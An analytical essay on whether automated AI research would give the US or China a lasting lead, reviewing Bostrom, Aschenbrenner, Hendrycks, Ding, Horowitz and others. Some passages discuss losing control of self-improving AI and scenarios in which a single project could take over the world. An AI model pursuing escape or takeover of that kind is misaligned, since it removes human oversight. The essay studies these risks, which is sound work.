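# How automated AI research affects strategic competition between states

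## What automated AI research is and what a national lead consists of

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, including proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. Researchers at the leading laboratories now give a growing share of this work to models their laboratories built a few months earlier. This matters to governments because a country whose AI helps build better AI might pull ahead of its rivals and gain better tools for staying ahead as its lead grew. People who study this disagree about whether it would happen, how long the lead would last and whether it would be desirable. Most of the evidence concerns the United States and China, and much of it comes from companies with a stake in the conclusions.

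### One turn of the research cycle

AI research is a cycle that starts with an idea. For example, a researcher might suspect that a language model would learn more from its training data if the easier texts came first. To test this, someone writes code to sort the texts and changes the program that feeds them to the model. The researcher then trains two small models for a few hours on a few chips, one on sorted texts and one on unsorted texts, and compares them. Most ideas fail at this stage. The laboratory tests the rest in larger trials, because a technique that helps a small model may not help a big one. It then uses the best ideas in a large training run that can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Staff test the finished model for ability and dangerous behaviour, and use its failures to develop the next round of ideas.

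A real laboratory does all of this at once, in hundreds of overlapping projects. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tries to describe the whole job and divides the cycle into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work more coarsely, by job. Research scientists choose hypotheses, design experiments and decide which experiments get chips. Research engineers write and debug code, keep training runs going and collect data, and AI systems began taking on the engineers' work first.

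AI systems have advanced furthest in coding. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's AI model, access to the cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally take two to three days.

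Claude can also run experiments once somebody has set the goal. In April 2026 Anthropic published results from a team of Claude agents working on an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. A score of 0% meant the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it performed as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

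Agents watch for faults during large training runs, and in evaluations models grade more of other models' answers than any human staff could read. The work left to people is mostly making choices. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that people at the company, which makes ChatGPT, still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. This may be changing. A follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026), credits people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but reports that the company's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for the early training of GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

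Anthropic and OpenAI both sell the systems they are describing, and reports of rapid automation make their products look more capable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provides an outside check on Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) points to the same division of labour, in which AI speeds up the company's researchers but cannot yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

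### Better methods and more chips

AI progress draws on researchers, compute (the computing power of AI chips), data and methods, meaning the architectures, training recipes and tricks that a laboratory knows. A laboratory can build a better model by using more chips, or it can learn to get more out of the chips it has. Getting more capability from the same compute is software progress. One measure of it is the amount of compute that a laboratory needs to reach a fixed training loss, which is the error a model makes when it predicts its training data. Toner and colleagues report that some companies have begun to track this under the name of effective compute. Roughly:

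effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of methods

A lead that rests on software progress depends on secrecy far more than a lead in chips does, because a rival can copy, steal or rediscover a training method but has to buy chips and find electricity for them. If a laboratory with 10,000 chips finds a method that reaches the same loss with half the compute, its chips do the work of 20,000, and it catches up with a rival that has 20,000 chips and trains the old way. If the rival then learns the method, its chips do the work of 40,000 and it is ahead two to one again.

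In practice, a lead in methods is hard to separate from a lead in chips, because new methods come out of experiments and experiments use chips. OpenAI reports that it ran more experiments per experimenter in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. The company's compute had also grown, so its agents cannot account for all of the increase.

Automation also lets compute do some of the work of researchers. A research agent is a language model set up to run research tasks by itself, with tools, code and a goal to optimise, and it needs chips just as experiments do. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices. To the extent that agents can do researchers' work, a country with plenty of chips can make up for a shortage of researchers, and a country with gifted researchers but few chips loses part of its advantage.

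### From Good's machine to recursive self-improvement

Irving John Good, a British mathematician, gave the classic account of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought that building the first one would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought.

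For decades this remained theory. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, discusses Good alongside the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose "Gödel machines" are hypothetical programs that rewrite themselves only after proving that the change is an improvement. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recast Good's argument in economic terms, as a question about the returns a mind gets from using its intelligence to improve itself. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028, The Information reported. In September 2026 OpenAI declared the intern goal met. At about the same time, Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*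 (Kahn, 2026).

In partial automation, AI systems do some of the tasks and people do the rest. Frontier laboratories are now at this stage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports an index by which Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad request while a person supervised.

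Full automation means that AI systems drive the whole research process, including choosing what to work on. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model, uses that choice to separate the top two levels of its five-level scale of autonomy. A system at the fourth level plans and runs research within objectives that people have set, while a system at the fifth also identifies the objectives.

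Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better successors, which are better still at building the next ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process builds on its own results, so the loop need not involve a single program rewriting its own code. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" more narrowly, for a system that can design and develop its own successor entirely by itself. That meaning is closer to full automation as defined here.

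The difference matters because a fully automated laboratory could still slow down if each advance were harder to find than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this with a reproduction number, R, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. In the simplest case, a gain of one unit in research ability brings a further gain of R units in the next development cycle and R² in the cycle after that. If R is 0.5, the total gain approaches two units and the process dies out. If R is above 1, every cycle adds more than the last. To cross that threshold, gains in research ability must outpace the growing difficulty of the problems, and no particular level of intelligence guarantees that they will. A laboratory might cross it while people still do part of the work. Epoch AI notes that an intelligence explosion could, on some definitions, begin well before full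 automation.

### Why companies stand in for states

The AI race people describe between the United States and China is mostly between companies. Private firms build the frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and decide who may use them. A state's position depends on its firms, the chips they can get, and its power over both. It can subsidise a company, buy from it, regulate it or compel it to help in a crisis. It can also block the sale of chips to a rival's companies, as the United States has done to China since 2022.

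That power is limited. Companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, and Toner and colleagues found that the public record of this depends almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose. They consider it possible that an enormous acceleration could happen secretly inside a company, with few visible effects until its systems began operating outside it. A government could then misjudge the size of its own country's lead. Companies also withhold information from domestic competitors as well as foreign ones. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

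A national lead is the distance between a country's best model and the best model from abroad, so it need not change when one American company overtakes another. Assigning a model to a country takes some judgement. The data table behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro under the United Kingdom because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although the American firm Alphabet owns the company.

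### Measuring a lead in months

A lead here is the number of months a follower takes to reach a capability after the leader does. If an American model first passes a test in January and a Chinese model first passes it in August, the lead on that test was seven months. A gap in benchmark scores, by contrast, is the difference between two models' results on the same day. That gap can be converted into months by dividing it by the rate at which the leader has been gaining points, but that rate changes.

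Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the leader had been gaining 8 points a year, so that a follower 8 points behind was 12 months behind. After a 90% speed-up, the leader would gain about 15 points a year, and an 8-point gap would equal just over six months.

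A lead can stay the same in time while growing in capability. If automated research doubled the pace of progress, a follower that stayed exactly six months behind would face a capability gap twice as wide as before. Analysts could then disagree about whether the lead had grown and both be correct, so any claim about how automated research affects a lead has to specify whether the lead is measured in time or capability.

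Measuring a lead in months also has weaknesses. The gap can be measured only for capabilities that the follower has already matched, so nobody knows how long the lead on the newest capability will last until the follower matches that too. Comparisons of released models also leave out whatever a laboratory is using privately. A lead lasts only while the leader keeps advancing, which is why Anthropic, in discussing a possible pause in AI development, warns that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

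### Three views, and where they part

The lasting-lead view is that the first state to automate AI research stays ahead, because each improvement in its AI speeds up the next. The diffusion view is that the lead is short or matters little, because methods and models spread to rivals and the benefits go to whoever puts AI to use. The shared-danger view is that the race harms every state, including the winner, because it pushes laboratories to hand research to systems that people cannot reliably control.

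The disagreement comes down to these questions:

- Does automated research speed itself up, or do harder problems and scarce compute hold it back?
- Can outsiders tell how good a laboratory's AI is at research, and does what the laboratories publish help their rivals?
- How far can a follower get with open research tools, and with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run?
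- If methods spread, do chips still decide who gains?
- Can a state turn a lead of some months into military or economic power before the others catch up?
- Can people keep control of AI systems that build their own successors, while they are also trying to build them faster than a rival does?

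## The case that automated research gives the leading state a lasting advantage

The view that the lead would last goes back to the book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could end up dictating the future. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. To dictate the future, a project would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources great enough for complete world domination.

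*Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarises Bostrom's reasoning for an online reading group. In the historical examples he considered, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Such a gap rarely lets anyone dominate, because technology doesn't change enough in that time. A fast "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, could make the same gap decisive. If one project were six months ahead and takeoff lasted three months, the leader would have a superintelligence before its nearest rival began takeoff. Even in a slower takeoff, the runner-up might be far behind when the leader finished, because progress would be fastest near the end.

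Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in the same post that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought unlikely. The objection is weaker against a state, because the United States and China each have a large share of the world's AI researchers, so either could outcompete the rest with a much smaller jump. Bostrom also expected governments that saw an intelligence explosion coming to monitor AI projects or take control of them.

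### From automated researchers to military dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to nations in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he imagines a laboratory whose AI can do everything its researchers do. He estimates that the chips available around 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and that these automated researchers would soon work at 10 to 100 times human speed. People had been improving the efficiency of AI methods roughly threefold a year. A decade at that rate would multiply efficiency by about 100,000, and Aschenbrenner thinks the automated researchers could probably achieve the same gain in a year or less.

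That is a tenfold speed-up from about a million times more research effort. Aschenbrenner assumes that most of the extra effort would be wasted, mainly because the automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than people had. He still expects a tenfold gain because they could choose better experiments and check every line of code before running an experiment. This figure matters most to his argument, but the support for it is thin. Colleagues at AI laboratories agreed with him that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10.

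Aschenbrenner makes the military argument in a later chapter, *The free world must prevail*, using the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligence compressed a century of military research into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years would be just as decisive. He thinks such a lead would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. In a very rapid intelligence explosion, he thinks a lead of "mere months" might be enough.

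Aschenbrenner thinks the United States could lose its lead, because China could build power plants and data centres faster and steal what it failed to invent. In his view, a person could explain the key training methods in a one-hour call. If a spy stole the trained model itself, China would have a copy of the automated researcher and could then overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions. So he expects a lasting lead only for a country that can keep its secrets, and he wrote that American laboratories were nowhere near secure enough.

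Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a similar argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* but are more cautious about the outcome. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They call fully automated AI research "intelligence recursion". In their example, one AI does world-class research at 100 times human pace, and its operators make 10,000 copies. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, they write, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Like Aschenbrenner, they allow for a great deal of wasted effort but have no measurement to support the factor of ten.

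Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage a state could gain. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance, perhaps by locating rivals' hidden submarines, and would leave those rivals at the state's mercy. They think automated AI research could put a state ahead of its rivals even without an intelligence explosion, and that the first mover's advantage might last for years or indefinitely. But they oppose trying for a monopoly, because they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt and think the state would probably lose control of its AI.

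Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call these arguments the "dominance doctrine" and divide it into three steps: automated research gives one actor a lead in AI that nobody can close, the actor turns that lead into a decisive strategic advantage, and it then neutralises its opponents by force or threat. Some proponents hope that the winner would offer a deal instead. Aschenbrenner, for instance, would have the United States promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for limits on the spread of dangerous AI. Amadori and colleagues point out that the doctrine assumes the winner can control the AI it has built.

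Anthropic predicted in a pitch deck that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles. By May 2026, the company said that Chinese laboratories were close behind and that governments still had to secure a lasting American lead.

### How a lead in chips could renew itself

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, argues that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" and eventually into a durable lead in AI. In its account, a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, which let it get more out of those chips. This effect grows as AI systems do more of the research.

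If Anthropic is right, a rival that copies the leader's methods would still lack the chips to discover the next ones. The leader could keep replacing the secrets it loses, so its lead in methods would depend less on secrecy.

Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, puts the lead at seven months in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, written with Duffy and colleagues. He attributes the lead partly to American export controls on chips, and he too describes AI progress as self-reinforcing.

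Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by cutting off Chinese laboratories' access to American chips and models. These laboratories smuggle the chips or use them in data centres abroad. They also train their own models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation, and Anthropic says they use American models to speed up their own AI research. An American company that sells research agents widely may therefore be giving its rivals part of the same speed-up.

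The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, governments have closed both channels and the American lead is 12 to 24 months and growing. When an American laboratory releases a model with a major new ability, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the other, governments have failed to act and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China has put its models to use faster in its economy and armed forces, and this has shifted the balance of power in its favour. Anthropic considers model capability the most important part of the competition, but in this second scenario faster adoption outweighs a small American lead in capability.

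Anthropic also expects "an ongoing contest for advantage" rather than a race with a finish line after which one side has won for good. This is a weaker claim than Bostrom's or Aschenbrenner's, since a country could hold a two-year lead for a long time without being able to dominate anyone. Jessica Brandt, another fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks "race" may be the wrong word, because the margin of victory doesn't matter in a race. She compares the competition to a decathlon.

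Anthropic would gain from the policies it recommends. It sells models that compete with Chinese ones, and tighter controls on chips, action against distillation and government support for exports of American AI would each weaken its competitors or enlarge its market. It also offers the range of 12 to 24 months as a judgement, without a calculation that others could check.

### The argument in six premises

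Taken together, these writers supply an argument with six premises, though none of them defends all six:

1. AI systems will do enough AI research to speed up progress severalfold, and the speed-up will not fade as further advances get harder to find.
2. One state's laboratories will reach this point months before any rival's.
3. Rivals will not be able to copy, steal or rediscover the leader's methods fast enough to close the gap, or get the same help from open tools and open models.
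4. When a rival does automate its research it will get a smaller speed-up, mainly because it has fewer chips.
5. The leader will be able to turn its lead into military or economic power before its rivals reach the same capability.
6. The leader will keep control of its AI systems, and no rival will stop it by force.

The first four premises are enough for a lead in AI that lasts and grows, but a decisive strategic advantage requires all six. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, there would be about a 41% chance that the first four were all true and about a 26% chance that all six were. They aren't independent, since a very large speed-up, for example, would also give rivals less time to respond before the leader had turned its research into power. Even so, someone can find each premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

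The third premise doesn't require perfect secrecy. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), notes that copying and implementing an idea takes time, so whoever has the idea first may be the only one using it for a while, even after publishing it. If research ran ten times faster and copying took as long as before, the leader would make ten times as much progress during that delay. He expects openness to make it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits of AI. He also warns that sharing code and scientific results could make the race closer and leave less time for safety measures that slow development.

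### The arithmetic of a lead

Faster progress widens the leader's lead in capability, but whether the lead also grows when measured in months depends on what happens when the follower automates. Suppose the leader is 8 months ahead when it automates its research, and its pace then triples. The follower needs 8 months at the old pace to reach the same threshold. Meanwhile, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at the old pace, so the gap in capability triples.

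If the follower's pace now triples too, it will cover those 24 months of progress in 8 months, so it will still reach each new capability 8 months after the leader.

The table continues the example and adds a follower with fewer chips, whose pace only doubles when it automates. The figures show progress beyond the threshold, measured in months of work at the old pace.

| Months since the leader automated | Leader | Follower whose pace triples | Follower whose pace doubles |
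|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| 8 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 48 | 24 | 16 |
| 32 | 96 | 72 | 48 |

The follower whose pace triples stays 24 months of progress behind. The one whose pace doubles falls further behind in both capability and time, reaching the 24-month mark 12 months after the leader and the 96-month mark 24 months after. Those lags of 12 and 24 months happen to match the two ends of Anthropic's range, but the leader has to run at triple pace for 32 months before its lead reaches 24 months.

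If the speed-up keeps rising as the AI improves, the gap in capability keeps widening. Suppose each laboratory's pace rises again, to nine times the old pace, once it is 24 months of progress past the threshold. The leader gets there in month 8 and the follower in month 16. By then the leader is 72 months of progress ahead, but the follower still reaches every capability 8 months after the leader, because it goes through the same accelerations 8 months later. Amadori and colleagues describe a gap that "could only grow over time", which holds for capability. The lead in time grows only if the follower is slower than the leader was at the same level of capability. Self-improving AI is therefore not enough to lengthen a lead in time, and the argument also depends on its fourth premise or some other lasting handicap for the follower.

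*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* simulates three closed laboratories that share little with one another. The leader starts at the point where its gains just sustain themselves from one development cycle to the next, while the other two start below it. The gap between the leader and the others gradually widens. The paper's parameters are illustrative, so the result shows that the mechanism can work but does not estimate how large the effect would be.

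Secrecy can handicap a follower too. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, imagines a set of projects that can each use all public discoveries plus their own private ones. The project with the most private discoveries leads, even if it discovers far less than the others combined. Its lead over the second project grows as long as it adds private discoveries faster. As evidence that large secret projects can hold a lead, Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. As a counterexample, he notes that Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled blueprints and expertise abroad.

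Even if the leading state's lead in time never grows, faster progress would widen its lead in capability, perhaps by enough to dominate a rival. Kokotajlo estimates that, during the Industrial Revolution and after, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world. If progress ran 10 times faster, a 3-year lead would cover as much change, and if it ran 100 times faster, so would a lead of about 4 months. He therefore estimated a chance of at least 30% that a single project would become able to take over, even without a sudden jump in AI capability. He later wrote that his original argument had a big mistake, so this probability deserves little weight. The conversion from months to years of progress is simple multiplication, and Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War also depends on it.

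The lead in time also matters because it limits how long the leader can pause without falling behind. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be far enough ahead to "cash in" part of its lead on safety, perhaps by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion. A leader that was 8 months ahead would still be 2 months ahead after that pause, but one that was only 2 months ahead would be 4 months behind.

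## The case that the advantage is short or minor

Some sceptics of a lasting lead doubt the third of the six premises, that rivals will be unable to copy or rediscover the leader's methods in time. Others doubt the fifth, that the leader can turn its lead into power before rivals reach the same capability. Both groups talk about diffusion, but the first means the spread of knowledge from one country to another, and the second means the spread of a technology into everyday use within a country. Neither kind depends on the other. A state might keep its methods secret for years and never get its factories to use them, or it might lose its secrets within a month and still gain the most because its firms and armed forces were quickest to change how they work.

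### Why being first may buy little time

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which he called enabling technologies because they have uses in almost every industry. Companies have commercial reasons to develop such technologies and copy each other, so the technologies spread faster than purely military ones. Railways, for example, let nineteenth-century armies mass troops far more quickly, but merchants also wanted fast freight, so companies built dense networks around the world and no country could keep an advantage in railways for long. Stealth aircraft, by contrast, have no civilian market and are expensive and complicated to build, so few countries have copied them.

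According to Horowitz's adoption capacity theory, how fast a military innovation spreads and who gains from it depend on its price and on how much an armed force must reorganise to adopt it. The price depends on the hardware and on whether civilians buy the same thing. Reorganisation includes changes to whom the force promotes and which jobs carry prestige. If a technology is cheap and sold commercially, most states can get it, and who benefits depends on their ability to reorganise.

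Every country in Europe got railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to work out how to use them together to move an army quickly. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, and Germany won the Battle of France with a new way of combining them. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but fell behind Japan and the United States in using it. It was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and at first it wanted carriers mainly for planes that would spot for its battleships. Japan and the United States had less invested in battleships, and they turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. Horowitz thought the United States now risked falling behind in the same way as the Royal Navy, because a military that believes it is ahead has trouble making the case for change.

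Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems that do a single task, and his conclusion depended on several conditions, including cost. He expected AI to spread quickly if computing power kept getting cheaper, and slowly if only the richest companies and countries could afford to develop the best systems. At the frontier, the second possibility now looks closer to the truth. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of Congress that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, planned to spend a little over $53 billion over three years. Horowitz also expected a finished system to need far less computing power than its training did. That is true of a single copy but not of thousands of research agents, so a rival that stole the model but had fewer chips could not use it on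 the same scale.

In 2018 Horowitz could also point to the openness of AI research, since Google had given away its machine-learning software TensorFlow and researchers published their findings on principle. American companies now share less of their best research, according to Chan, while many Chinese laboratories still release their models' weights with detailed technical reports. American researchers can therefore read about the workings of many of the best Chinese models, but Chinese researchers have to find out about American methods in other ways.

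Despite all this, Chinese laboratories have stayed fairly close. Chan, like Anthropic, puts their best models at least several months behind. He attributes the small gap to more efficient methods and to the smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation that Anthropic wants to stop. He thinks distillation can improve a model only up to a point, and that Chinese laboratories have also made real advances of their own. DeepSeek, for example, developed a form of attention (the operation by which a model relates each word in a text to the others) that needs less computation, and other Chinese laboratories such as Z.ai adopted it.

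That fits Horowitz's account of a commercial technology, and it happened despite costs that he expected to slow the spread. But people were still doing most of the research while Chinese laboratories were keeping up, so the record can't show whether a follower could keep up with a laboratory whose AI did most of its research.

Horowitz considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle intellectual tasks in general rather than just one kind. He accepted that being first would matter if it locked in economic or military leadership before anyone else could follow, but he thought it unlikely that AGI would arrive so abruptly or that one country would be far enough ahead. AGI was outside the scope of his paper and he didn't argue the point at length, so his theory gives only a limited reason to doubt the scenario that matters most to Bostrom and Aschenbrenner.

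### Power from use rather than invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks why some countries rose during past industrial revolutions and others did not. The usual explanation is that a country rises by dominating a leading sector, a new and fast-growing industry such as cotton textiles or chemicals. It innovates first, earns exceptional profits while it has no competitors, and uses them to become powerful. A government that believes this should try to get ahead in the newest industry and guard its secrets.

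In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, which improve work in many industries. These gains take decades to arrive because firms have to reorganise and large numbers of ordinary engineers have to learn to apply the technology. The country that gains most is the one that spreads the technology most widely through its economy, even if another country invented it.

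Ding's clearest example is the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States took over economic leadership from Britain. He told The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, that the United States was then "very far from the scientific research frontier". Britain and Germany were ahead of it in chemical innovation. In Ding's account, the Americans were better at spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across industries, and they had more mechanical engineers who could use them. Germany's chemists made it dominant in dyes, but that helped its economy as a whole less than better machinery helped the American one.

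A state that led the world in automated AI research could end up in Germany's position if its hospitals, factories and offices were slow to use the results. Suppose one country gets a new kind of AI eight months before another, but its firms take ten years to put it to full use and the other country's firms take seven. The second country finishes 28 months earlier. The first country would need a lead of more than three years to finish first.

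Ding's evidence is limited to three historical cases, and it takes judgement to decide which technology mattered most in each. For the first industrial revolution he picks cheap iron, which made early mechanisation possible, where other historians might have chosen steam. His cases also explain who led the world economy after several decades, whereas Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of one to three years could be enough to disarm a rival. If Aschenbrenner is right, the contest could be over before differences in adoption had time to matter.

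### Why adoption runs slower than invention

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give reasons to expect AI to spread as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies. They distinguish four stages: invention (creating new AI methods), innovation (developing products that use them), adoption (deciding to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social process by which a product becomes part of how people work). A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new writing, illustrates three of these with an example from law. Building the next large language model is invention, using it to make a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

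Invention and adoption each have their own limits on speed, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades. Automated AI research would mainly speed up invention. A hospital would still have to test a new system, train its staff and settle who is liable for its mistakes, and this would take just as long if the model had been developed in three months instead of a year.

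Narayanan's slides on the same argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, use the electrification of factories as a precedent. The first factory owners to install electric motors often put one where the steam engine had been, and gained little. The big gains came decades later, once owners had rearranged the machines to suit the flow of production and changed how their employees worked. The motors had been on sale for years by then, so better motors alone would not have brought the gains much sooner.

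"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. The paper rejects a fast takeoff and expects people to remain in control of AI. It describes this as a worldview and the median outcome it expects, and attaches no probabilities. It is more useful as a list of what has to happen between a laboratory result and a change in national income than as a forecast of how many years those steps will take.

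### What Beijing says it wants

According to Ding, China's leaders, including Xi Jinping, draw on the same history of industrial revolutions and conclude that China must compete in a fourth one driven by AI. Their official plans prioritize using AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, launched the AI+ Initiative in August 2025, with targets for bringing AI into science and technology, industry, public services, governance and international cooperation. The initiative built on a 2017 national plan that called for AI in manufacturing, health care, transport and the armed forces.

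Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026, in testimony published by the Brookings Institution, that Chinese policymakers want AI to be a general-purpose technology that raises productivity across the economy, and are not aiming at AGI. He said that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if the only contest were over compute and AGI, but that China is running "several different AI races". These include getting more out of fewer chips, getting as many people as possible to use Chinese models, and putting AI into physical machines. The Chinese company Unitree reported making more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan said American companies are still among the leaders in self-driving cars and in AI models for robots, though they may find it harder to manufacture at scale.

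*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes two feedback loops through which wide use might also improve the technology. In the digital loop, Chinese laboratories release open models at little or no cost, developers around the world adapt them, and the laboratories learn from the results. Developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. In the physical loop, factories and robot makers use the cheap models, their machines generate data that nobody can collect from the internet, and developers train better models on that data. Chinese firms may list data as an asset on their balance sheets.

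American export controls restrict the chips that Chinese laboratories need for the digital loop. Luong argues that the controls do much less to slow the physical loop, because factories can run efficient open models without the most advanced hardware. The evidence for the digital loop is better, since anyone can count downloads and variants. Luong says only that industrial data "may compound" into an advantage. If it does, the diffusion view would have to allow for a lasting lead, held by the country with the most factories using AI.

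A state that announces a strategy of wide use may also fail to carry it out. Ding has argued that China has been worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them.

### Whether China is racing at all

China's AI developers often sound less patient than its planners. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology event, that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. She said there was already an actionable path to it (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). In September researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The report sets out a route to AI that improves without human intervention, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*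 (2026). *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported in November that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, had called recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight.

These statements show ambition but are not enough to show that Chinese laboratories are close. Luo was speaking to policymakers and investors, whose support her field needs. According to *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统*, an October article in the Chinese trade publication Leiphone, Chinese projects were automating the tools that build AI, but nobody yet dared let a system alter its own model's weights.

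Still, at least some Chinese laboratories seem to be racing toward AGI. Chan acknowledged in April that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving it. His claim was about policymakers and the industry as a whole, so it can be true even if several important laboratories have different aims. Those laboratories matter because a handful of companies would be enough to automate AI research, whatever the rest of the economy was doing.

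Translation adds to the confusion. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* usually appears in English as "artificial general intelligence", but Luong notes that in Chinese documents it refers to AI with broad abilities, which need not match a human's. English readers can therefore misread a call for versatile software as evidence of a race to AGI.

The official strategy also doesn't clearly show what Beijing would do with more chips. A government that cared most about productivity would promote cheap, efficient models, but so would one that wanted to build the most powerful AI and couldn't get the hardware. Luong leaves open whether China's approach is a preference or a response to constraints, and Chan thinks both have shaped it. China's enormous effort to produce its own AI chips would serve either aim. Its behaviour once chips are less scarce would be better evidence. If Chinese laboratories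 then put most of the extra compute into experiments and research agents rather than into serving customers, the case that China puts productivity ahead of building the most powerful AI would look much weaker.

### A technology that does its own research

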